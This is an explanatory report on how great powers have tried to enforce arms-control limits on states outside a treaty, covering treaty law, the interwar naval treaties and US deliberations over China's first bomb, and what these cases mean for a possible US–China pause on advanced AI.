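# Great-power enforcement of arms-control agreements against states that did not join: the historical record and its bearing on a US–China AI pause

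## Enforcing a treaty on states that did not join

An arms-control treaty, in which states agree to limit or give up certain weapons or military activities, binds only the states that accept it. A rival or neighbour outside the treaty can still build what the members gave up. Since the 1920s, the strongest states have repeatedly tried to impose such limits on outsiders by refusing to sell equipment, cutting off trade, threatening allies, searching ships and bombing nuclear plants.

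If the United States and China agreed to stop developing advanced AI, they would face the question of whether they could make other countries stop too. So far the two governments have agreed to much less than a halt. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. People outside government are discussing wider agreements. Goldstein and Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington will need to be ready to use threats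 to get a mutual one.

A US–China agreement to pause AI would not bind other countries. The policy writer Dean Ball, whose questions appear in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, asks whether the United States would have to impose capital controls to stop its investors from funding chip factories and laboratories elsewhere, or revoke researchers' passports. He also asks whether the agreement would have to include every country able to host large data centres. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, thinks a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo the benefit of its members' restraint. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that members would therefore press other states to sign.

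### How a state becomes bound, and how it leaves

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, contains the general rules. It defines a party as a state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a "third State", or outsider.

Signing a treaty usually does not make a state a party. Where the treaty requires ratification, a signature shows only that the government is willing to continue the process, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, normally by handing a formal document to whoever keeps the treaty's records. The time between signing and ratifying allows the government to win approval at home. A state that did not sign can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification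 but is possible only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree.

A signature carries one duty, which is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it, so it is not a party. The common term "non-signatory" therefore does not cover every state outside a treaty.

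A party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party generally cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, in which case it must give twelve months' notice. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends a state's future duties but does not affect obligations or legal situations that the treaty created while the state was a party.

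Outsiders can also give a party a reason to leave. Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. Finke suggests that for an AI agreement, one likely change of this kind is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A court would probably not accept the argument, since anyone drafting an AI treaty today can foresee that change. But the argument would still carry political weight, and it explains why members care so much about enforcement.

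### The third-state rule and the ways round it

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that did not join unless that state consents. Article 35 allows a duty only if the treaty's parties intend it and the outside state expressly accepts it in writing. For rights, Article 36 presumes the outside state's assent unless that state indicates otherwise.

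The parties also cannot use force to obtain a state's consent, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. The article mentions only force, so on the usual reading a government that joins a treaty to escape an export ban has given valid consent.

The rule protects states outside a treaty from legal duties but does much less to protect them from pressure. Two states can agree, without any other state's consent, not to sell advanced chips to countries outside their agreement. An outsider breaks no law by continuing the activity the treaty restricts, and the sellers usually break none by refusing to sell, unless they promised otherwise in a trade agreement. Much past enforcement relied on this kind of pressure. But an enforcer claiming that the outsider is obliged to stop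 needs another source of obligation, and few exist.

The UN Security Council is the most powerful means of enforcing a treaty on states that did not join. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it considers those inadequate, it may take military action, including blockade (Article 42). UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25) and not to assist a state against which the UN is taking enforcement action (Article 2(5)). The Council's authority therefore still rests on consent, which each state gave in general form when it joined the UN. The Council can rely on that consent later for purposes the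 state never had in mind, as it did in 2004 when Resolution 1540 ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups.

A decision of this kind needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Any of the five can therefore veto a decision by voting against it, though in practice an abstention does not block one. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully, but this requirement does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself as well as measures against states it wants to protect.

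To enforce a US–China halt through the UN Security Council, the United States and China would need seven votes besides their own and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. The Council could not act against either of them for cheating, however, because each could veto the resolution.

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter provides little basis for enforcing an arms-control treaty on states that did not join it. The article directs the UN to ensure that non-member states follow the Charter's principles as far as peace and security require. But the duty falls on the UN, lawyers dispute whether the article binds non-members at all, and nearly every state has since joined the UN. The principles are also general ones, such as settling disputes peacefully, and do not limit any particular weapon. Article 2(7) may matter more to AI. It bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic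 jurisdiction of any state", which is how a government might well describe a data centre on its own soil, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

A treaty's rule can also bind states that did not join if it becomes customary law, though this is slower. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention confirms this possibility. Custom forms when states generally follow a practice and treat it as a legal duty. For example, Wikipedia's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* records that the United States and India are not parties to the convention but accept parts of it as binding on all states. An AI halt could hardly rely on custom, because there is no general practice of refraining from large training runs, and a state that objects steadily while a custom is forming is usually not bound by it.

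Parties can also promise one another to try to keep outsiders from acting against a treaty. The standard example is *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which counts as arms control because Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent. In Article X, reproduced in the British *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967*, each party undertakes "to exert appropriate efforts, consistent with the Charter of the United Nations", so that "no one" acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles or purposes.

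"No one" in Article X includes outsiders, but only the parties have a duty under it. A non-party that built a base would not breach the treaty, though a party that ignored the base might. The article does not define "appropriate efforts", and its reference to the UN Charter rules out any use of force that the Charter forbids. It also has no enforcement body. The US National Academies describe the treaty's governance as highly decentralised, with no separate international organisation. Article X gives the parties a shared commitment to object, and grounds for pressing any member that would prefer not to.

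### Three kinds of target

Discussions of enforcement tend to group together states in quite different legal positions. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) provides an example of each position. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires all other members to remain without nuclear weapons.

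India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only countries that have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Conversation's *A new nuclear arms race is accelerating* (2026). Because India never joined, its nuclear weapons do not violate the treaty.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but announced its withdrawal in 2003, and other states still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. Membership counts therefore differ. The Conversation gives 190 states, while the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives 191 by including North Korea.

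Iran belongs to the NPT, but other members accuse it of cheating. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the inspection arrangement that the NPT requires, because it had not answered questions about undeclared nuclear material. The first strikes on Iran's nuclear sites came the next day (VCDNP, 2026). The agreement has stayed in force through the war that followed. In June 2026 France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States quoted the agency's director general as saying that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). In November, Iranian members of parliament were still debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

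Evidence about states in one of these positions can mislead about states in another. A member has accepted inspections, so inspectors have declared sites, records and a baseline that help them notice when something is missing. There is also a procedure for complaints. A later draft resolution asked the IAEA's director general to report Iran to the Security Council. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, supported the resolution and noted that the agency's statute requires such a report. When a state has never joined, enforcers cannot cite a broken promise and often have much poorer information.

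States that join a treaty and states that stay out also differ in what they want. A government that joined may have had little interest in the weapon, or may value the benefits of membership enough to comply when others threaten to withdraw them. One that stayed out has often already decided that the weapon is worth the isolation. Success in bringing members back into compliance may therefore be a poor guide to the chances of stopping a determined outsider. A state that leaves a treaty poses a different problem, because it may keep equipment and training it acquired as a member.

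In an essay about states outside an AI agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team offers North Korea and Iran as good historical examples of how to deal with countries that defy a worldwide norm. Both countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On the first day of a US–China halt, almost every other country would be in the position of India, which never did. Some might later join under pressure and then cheat, and Iran would be the better comparison for them.

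### Tools and tests

The instruments that great powers have used vary less than the cases do. Enforcers often combine them, and the boundaries are not sharp.

| Tool | What the enforcing states do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Supply denial | Refuse to sell the materials, equipment or knowledge the weapon needs | Few suppliers, all of which refuse |
| Trade exclusion | Bar outsiders from trade in the goods a treaty covers | The outsider's need for the members' markets |
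| Sanctions | Cut a named state's wider trade, finance or aid | Other large economies joining in |
| Threats to withdraw protection | Tell an ally that troops or guarantees depend on its restraint | An ally with no other protector |
| Interdiction | Stop and search ships, aircraft or cargo | Good intelligence and a legal ground to board |
| Sabotage and force | Damage or destroy equipment and sites | Knowing where everything is |
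| Rewards for joining | Offer technology, money or security promises | Benefits the state cannot get outside |

Four tests apply to each of the following cases. The simplest is whether the target stopped its programme. A government can abandon, pause, slow or hide a programme, and the enforcers may not be able to tell which it has done. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 strikes. A year later, the four governments were complaining that inspectors still had no access to Iran's enrichment plants or its stockpile of enriched uranium. The strikes damaged the programme but also made it harder to know what was left. Even a confirmed halt does not always prove that the pressure worked, because some governments would have stopped anyway.

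Time also matters, both how long the pressure took to work and how long the result lasted. A delay of several years is a real gain against a weapon that takes a decade to build. AI development moves faster. Developers have completed a frontier data centre in around four months, according to figures that Finke cites.

Unity among the great powers needs to be assessed separately, because a target state backed by one of them can often withstand pressure from the others. Votes are a rough measure of that unity. In November 2025, when the IAEA's board called on Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, the Arms Control Association counted 19 of the 35 members in favour and 12 abstaining. China, Russia and Niger voted against. The resolution passed because no state has a veto on the board, but either China or Russia could have blocked it in the Security Council.

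The remaining test is how much the enforcers and others lose. The enforcers lose trade and sometimes lives, strain their alliances, and may have to give the target or a reluctant ally something in return. Civilians suffer under sanctions, and neighbours can be drawn into a war. VCDNP reports that after the strikes on Iran, Iran retaliated against Gulf states that had taken no part in them.

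## Naval limits between the world wars

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s were the first modern agreements in which the strongest states capped their own most powerful weapon, the battleship. During the First World War, the American and Japanese navies grew proportionately far more than Britain's (Hall 1982, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*). Japan's rising power in the Pacific, tension over China and fear of another naval race led the United States to call a conference in Washington, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The resulting treaty limited what its members could build and own, whereas the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons.

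### The Washington treaty

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. The treaty (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of these ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre above 16 inches.

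With a few exceptions, the treaty barred its parties from starting new capital ships for ten years. It also listed by name the ships they had to scrap. The American list included thirteen unfinished ships, though each party could convert two of the ships it was due to scrap into aircraft carriers. Japan gave up six unfinished ships and plans for eight more.

The five parties restricted their own shipyards and sales to limit what outsiders could acquire. Article XV barred yards in their territory from building an outsider a warship larger or more heavily armed than the parties allowed themselves. Article XVI required a party whose yards took an order for an outsider's warship to promptly tell the others the contract date, the date work began and the ship's dimensions. Article XVIII barred the parties from giving or selling their warships to any foreign navy.

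Article XVII closed another loophole by barring a party at war from taking over warships that its yards were building for another country. Britain had done this in 1914 with two battleships built for the Ottoman Empire. It renamed them *Agincourt* and *Erin*, and both appear on the treaty's scrapping list.

These rules were a form of supply denial, and in 1922 they affected nearly every possible customer, because few countries outside the five signatories could build a modern battleship. The Treaty of Versailles already restricted Germany, and Soviet Russia was emerging from civil war. But Article XV limited only the size and guns of each ship, so an outsider could still order as many 35,000-ton battleships as it could afford. The rules also did not constrain a country with large yards of its own.

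Parties to the treaty were the ones who exploited its first big gap. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and it did not limit submarines at all. When France ratified in 1923, it declared that the ratios could not extend to types of ship they did not already cover. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan spent the 1920s building up the types whose numbers were not limited, to make up for their smaller battle fleets.

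### The escalator clause

The London treaty of 1930 was meant to close that gap. Its text, reproduced on the naval-history website NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. Part III set total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, the ships that worried Britain most. France and Italy, both founding members of the naval system, signed the treaty but could not settle their rivalry in the Mediterranean, so they stayed outside Part III, which bound only the United States, Britain and Japan.

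Britain now faced a fixed limit of 150,000 tons of destroyers, the main defence against submarines, while its neighbours could build as many submarines as they liked. Article 21 allowed any of the three to exceed its limits if it judged that new building by an outsider had materially affected its security. It had to notify the other two of how much extra tonnage it needed, in which category and why, but it did not need their approval. The other two could then make a "proportionate increase" in the same category, even if the outsider posed no threat to them.

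People soon called this the escalator clause, and Britain used it in 1936. In June the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that he was considering using it (Hansard, 1936), and in July Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit. As background, the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported that countries outside the limits had started or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe, and that Britain had only 27 new destroyers due to replace 117 reaching the end of their official lives.

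The United States replied that it would "very reluctantly" keep the same amount. Japan could claim a proportionate share. Britain's 40,000 tons was about 27 per cent of its destroyer limit, and the same percentage of Japan's 105,500 tons was roughly 28,000. But Japan wanted to use most of this for submarines. Its September note listed 15,598 tons of submarines and 11,059 tons of destroyers, according to *Old Naval Vessels*, a New Zealand press report archived by Papers Past.

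Washington objected to using a destroyer allowance for submarines and suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 in its own right. In December Japan prepared to do so, citing national defence and Britain's decision to use the clause again for four cruisers. In reply, the United States accepted Japan's right to be the "sole judge" of whether its security required the extra submarines, according to a memorandum by the State Department officials Turner and Dooman. By 1 January 1937 Japan had formally invoked the clause for about 15,000 tons, as Papers Past's *Naval Freedom* reported.

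European submarine building had thus led to more British destroyers, and these to a larger Japanese submarine fleet in the Pacific. The New Zealand Herald doubted that Britain's decision was the real reason for the American and Japanese moves, and pointed instead to Japan's plans against the Soviet Union and its antagonism with the United States. The clause made such motives hard to challenge because nobody had to prove that an outsider's ships were the cause. The immediate damage was small because the extra ships were old and the limits expired on 31 December 1936 anyway.

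### Germany joins, Japan leaves

Britain also tried to bring outsiders under the limits through separate deals. The most important was the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, in which Germany accepted a ceiling of 35 per cent of British tonnage. According to Navy General Board, a naval-history site, this agreement brought Germany under the treaty rules. Since Britain was allowed 525,000 tons of capital ships, Germany was allowed 183,750 tons, slightly more than France had accepted in 1922.

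In return, Britain gave up the much tighter limits of the Treaty of Versailles, which had banned German submarines, without France's agreement. The bargain set a numerical limit on German naval rearmament but also made it legitimate. Germany broke the rules on individual ships, declaring the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons and building it at more than 41,000. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

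By then Japan had been outside the system for more than two years. On 29 December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty (formal text in *Chronik der Staatsverträge*, 1935). In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratios altogether and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), conceded that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty, but argued that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, which did not mean equal fleets.

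Under Article XXIII, if one party gave notice, the treaty ended for all five two years later. Japan's notice therefore ended it on 31 December 1936. Japan also walked out of the next London conference, in January 1936.

The United States, Britain and France signed a replacement treaty on 25 March 1936. It dropped the limits on total tonnage, regulated only the size and guns of individual ships, and required the signatories to share building plans at least four months before work began. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and the ban on building larger ones for countries outside the treaty.

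Japan could change the new treaty's terms before it took effect. Article 4 (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) reduced the maximum gun size from 16 inches to 14, but only if every party to the Washington treaty agreed by 1 April 1937. Britain planned to ask Japan to accept the smaller gun and to avoid any building that would make others invoke the escalator clause. According to a telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, invoking that clause could "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan refused the gun limit, and the maximum returned to 16 inches for everyone.

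### The 45,000-ton battleship

The 1936 treaty had a more careful escalator clause. Article 25 applied when a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits on size or guns. A party that wanted to depart from the limits in response had to state exactly what it intended, consult the other parties on keeping the departure to a minimum, and wait three months. This procedure depended on the parties being able to find out what the outside state was building.

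By early 1938 rumours were circulating of Japanese battleships far above 35,000 tons. A British member of Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons (Hansard (1938)), and Time magazine mentioned 46,000. On 5 February Britain, the United States and France asked Japan for information and assurances. In its note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), Britain said it would assume that Japan was building or had authorised oversized ships unless Japan replied with enough information by 20 February.

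Japan refused on 12 February, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament two days later (Hansard (1938)). According to the press summary in Papers Past's *Details Refused*, Japan called it unfair to imply that it was violating treaties it had not signed, and illogical to treat silence as proof of oversized ships. It offered to discuss only limits on total tonnage. Japan was right that it legally owed the three powers nothing. Naval circles in Tokyo said that the request had hardened the attitude of more moderate officers.

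The three powers were less united than their joint approach suggested. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that, at a meeting in London soon afterwards, the French representative said his government had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. He asked Britain and the United States to consider how the first departure from the treaty would affect the countries still observing it. France was thinking of its own position in Europe, where Germany had accepted the same limits and would also become free to exceed them.

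The threat of escalation had some effect. Japan's ambassador in London had privately asked what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. British officials wanted Japan to state that it had no oversized ships built, under way or planned, to provide figures for its largest ships and guns, and to give warning before any change. They did not expect the talks to succeed. At the end of March, Britain and the United States invoked the escalation clause, and Japan let it be known that it would not reply to their notes (Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938)).

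After three months of talks, Britain, France and the United States raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938. The First Lord, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that the new limit was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the powers could agree on (Hansard (1938)). Britain promised not to exceed 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that other European navies would do the same. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day. Italy accepted the new limit in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

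The suspicion about Japan was correct, but the rumours far understated the size of its ships. Japan had begun the *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. The new limit was still too low to match the ship that had prompted it, but it allowed Germany, which faced no threat from Japan, to build battleships 10,000 tons larger than the old limit had.

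An escape clause of this kind makes it safer to join a treaty while rivals stay out, and Britain might never have accepted a destroyer limit in 1930 without one. But when one member builds more ships in response to an outsider, other members have a reason to build too, and if the clause lets every member follow, they do not have to show that they need the ships. One country's building can then raise the limit for all. The consultation required by the 1936 treaty slowed this process and kept some limit in place, but countries that had no dispute with Japan could still use the higher limit.

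### What the limits achieved

*AI Dialogue with China*, an essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank opposed to binding AI agreements, argues that the Washington treaty merely reorganised naval competition in favour of the country willing to leave. According to the essay, Japan built the ships it wanted, while its former partners had shaped their fleets around limits Japan no longer recognised.

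This is partly right, since Japan started the *Yamato* several months before the others released themselves from the 35,000-ton limit. But Japan gave two years' notice, remained bound until the end of 1936, and then faced rivals who were free to respond. The ratio had also restrained the United States, which had a much larger industrial base and could have outbuilt Japan in an open race. American officials reportedly saw Japan's 1938 refusal as a challenge to such a race.

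The pause in battleship building was also long, lasting from late 1921 to the end of 1936 apart from a few permitted ships. The Washington schedule would have let Britain start ten battleships between 1931 and 1936, but the London treaty postponed all of them and removed nine existing capital ships from the American, British and Japanese battle fleets. These measures must have saved a great deal of money, although navies spent some of it on cruisers and submarines, and tight budgets would probably have stopped some of the battleships anyway.

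Hall concludes that the system failed to halt naval rivalry and that its collapse exposed the weakness of limits that did not cover every relevant country and type of weapon. He also credits it with letting Britain yield naval supremacy to the United States with very little friction, which its designers had not foreseen. Finke calls the Washington treaty a relative success. The treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, but Finke proposes four months for an AI agreement because an outsider might catch up so quickly.

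## The first nuclear plans and the Chinese bomb, 1945–1969

The naval treaties left outsiders free to build any warships their own shipyards could produce. In 1946 the United States proposed controls on atomic energy that were meant to cover every country. The Soviet Union refused them, and a secret Anglo-American effort to buy up the world's uranium did not stop the Soviets from testing a bomb in 1949. In 1963, when China was working on its own bomb, President John F. Kennedy asked the Soviet Union to help prevent it. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites.

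### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead directly to a bomb, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. The plan drew on a State Department study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which argued that inspectors could not reliably police national programmes because the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy overlapped too much. If the authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant under national control would be a clear warning, and other countries would have time to react.

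Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original study, thought these changes added nothing useful and would make Soviet acceptance almost impossible. Stopping a great power that seized the plants on its territory would probably require war, whatever the voting rules were.

The Soviet Union had strong reasons to refuse. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, and by then foreign officials would have surveyed Soviet mines and laboratories. Countries friendly to Washington would hold most of the votes in the new authority, and the veto was the main Soviet protection against such majorities. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning nuclear weapons before setting up controls, with existing bombs destroyed within three months. Stalin had ordered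 a crash bomb programme in August 1945, so better terms might not have changed his answer. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

### Buying up uranium and thorium

The United States and Britain were already trying to keep other countries from obtaining the raw materials for nuclear weapons. In June 1944 they created the Combined Development Trust, a secret purchasing agency chaired by General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project. Its most important contract covered the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, then the richest known source of uranium. The trust also sought thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into bomb material. By the end of 1945 officials estimated that it controlled about 97 per cent of the uranium output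 of the producing countries and 65 per cent of the thorium.

Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore, but it needed only four. Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, and mines in Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Central Asia supplied more. Low-grade uranium ore is also common, and a government willing to pay more can use it. A uranium shortage delayed the first Soviet reactor, so the uranium purchases may have gained some time, but they mainly secured supplies for American bombs.

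### Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev

China decided to build a bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union promised a sample bomb and helped plan a plutonium complex. According to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), the aid agreement began to collapse in June 1959, and Soviet assistance ended before China received the sample bomb or any of the complex's key components, leaving China to continue alone.

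In January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a treaty banning nuclear tests was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, wrote to him the next day that the United States and the Soviet Union could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to make China accept a test ban. Their reply in April covered diplomacy, offers of trade, blockade, sabotage, an invasion by Taiwan's forces, air raids and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The Chiefs thought open force unrealistic, because China might sign under pressure and then break its word. But they believed that Soviet cooperation could decide whether an air strike led to escalation or to "quick acquiescence". They also expected Moscow to have more influence than Washington over Beijing. Burr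 and Richelson conclude in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001) that the Chiefs had not grasped how deep the split between China and the Soviet Union was.

The Soviet Union would have wanted something in return for its help. In May 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, proposed private talks on China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin complained instead about the multilateral force, a planned NATO missile fleet that would give West Germany a part in decisions on nuclear weapons. Kennedy was willing to consider dropping the fleet, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved. Officials also discussed cruder ideas. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a White House meeting on the test ban in his diary for 21 June. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an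 Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows that the State Department's published edition of the entry left out his passage about an "accidental drop".

Harriman arrived in Moscow on 14 July to negotiate the treaty. Kennedy then instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent China's nuclear development. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant bombing. Bundy later dismissed the White House discussions of a strike as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But on 31 July, days after the talks ended, a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack on the Chinese programme.

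Khrushchev would not discuss it. Harriman reported on 18 July, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, that he had raised China with Khrushchev and Gromyko whenever he could, without success. Khrushchev played down the danger and said that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons.

In a State Department intelligence paper that September, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, Hughes (1963) judged that the Soviet leaders were clearly against a Chinese bomb. But a Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, and a leak about plans made with Washington would have badly damaged Khrushchev's standing among other communist parties. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev preferred to isolate China by getting as many countries as possible to join the test ban. A *Pravda* editor, Yuri Zhukov,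 told Harriman that if "all 130 countries" joined, developing nations, especially in Africa, would put heavy pressure on Beijing.

### Planning to act alone

In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, visited Washington and suggested a commando raid on China's nuclear installations. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down, and he wanted to avoid another failure like the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. The CIA director, John McCone, nevertheless agreed with Chiang to set up a joint planning group. In December the Joint Chiefs finished their plan for a conventional attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack.

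Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main argument against a strike. His 1963 study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance in Asia, because the United States could strike China but China could not strike American territory. He expected Beijing to use the bomb to deter attacks and gain prestige. In April 1964 he estimated that destroying the known sites would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, and warned that the United States might not have found every site. China could rebuild underground or retaliate against Taiwan and American bases.

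Johnson also saw a problem of timing. Other countries might accept an attack on a state that was openly flouting a worldwide arms-control agreement, but no such agreement yet covered the building of nuclear weapons. By the time governments had negotiated one, China would probably have tested a bomb and become an established nuclear power like France. The NPT later recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state.

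Some officials still wanted to act. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. Burr and Richelson think it is unclear whether he was endorsing an attack or only more analysis.

### September and October 1964

By late August satellite photographs had convinced CIA analysts that the Lop Nur site in western China could be ready for a test within two months. On 15 September Rusk, Bundy, McCone and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met for lunch to decide what to do. They preferred to let the test happen rather than attack alone and without provocation, though they would reconsider if the United States and China were already fighting. They also wanted to ask Moscow about a joint warning or joint military action. President Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy, agreed. According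 to McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), Rusk said at the lunch that he did not need to know the date of the test because he knew of no political action he would take if he had it.

Two days later officials argued again over a strike, according to a memorandum by Robert Komer of the White House staff. Henry Rowen of the Pentagon thought a limited conventional raid could destroy the two most important sites and delay China by two to five years. He pointed to how much Soviet power had grown in the fifteen years since the first Soviet test, and warned that China might have crude intercontinental missiles within fifteen years. Robert Johnson replied that repeating the attack every few years would be very difficult, and that countries such as Israel had their own reasons for wanting a bomb. Others feared setting a precedent that might encourage Egypt to attack Israel's nuclear facilities.

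Rowen was nearly right about the missiles, since China tested one at full intercontinental range in 1980. He was less right about China's behaviour, because it did not use its new weapons to launch the wave of attacks on its neighbours that Kennedy and Bundy had feared.

On 25 September Bundy again offered Dobrynin private talks. The ambassador did not answer directly, but he made clear that Moscow took a Chinese nuclear capability for granted and mentioned that the Soviet Union and China still had a treaty of alliance. Burr and Richelson judge that this response effectively settled the argument over a strike. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. President Johnson played down the danger and repeated American promises to defend Asian allies, and his government later tightened trade controls on equipment that could help the Chinese programme.

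### The question from Moscow in 1969

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969 and again in August. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The official replied that the United States would be very concerned and would want to stay out of the conflict.

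The question may have been sincere or meant to frighten Beijing. Later that month the CIA director told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign communist parties about a strike, which suggests that it was at least trying to put pressure on China. On 5 September a senior American official, Elliot Richardson, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met in Beijing six days later, and border talks began in October.

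A strike was also far riskier than it had been in 1964. China had since tested a nuclear-armed missile and a hydrogen bomb, although it could deliver few weapons.

### Why neither superpower attacked

China's size explains only part of the restraint. Kennedy once remarked that the Chinese had "only got a couple" of facilities. But the sites were deep inland, so a thorough attack would have been large and conspicuous, and China had the people and industry to rebuild.

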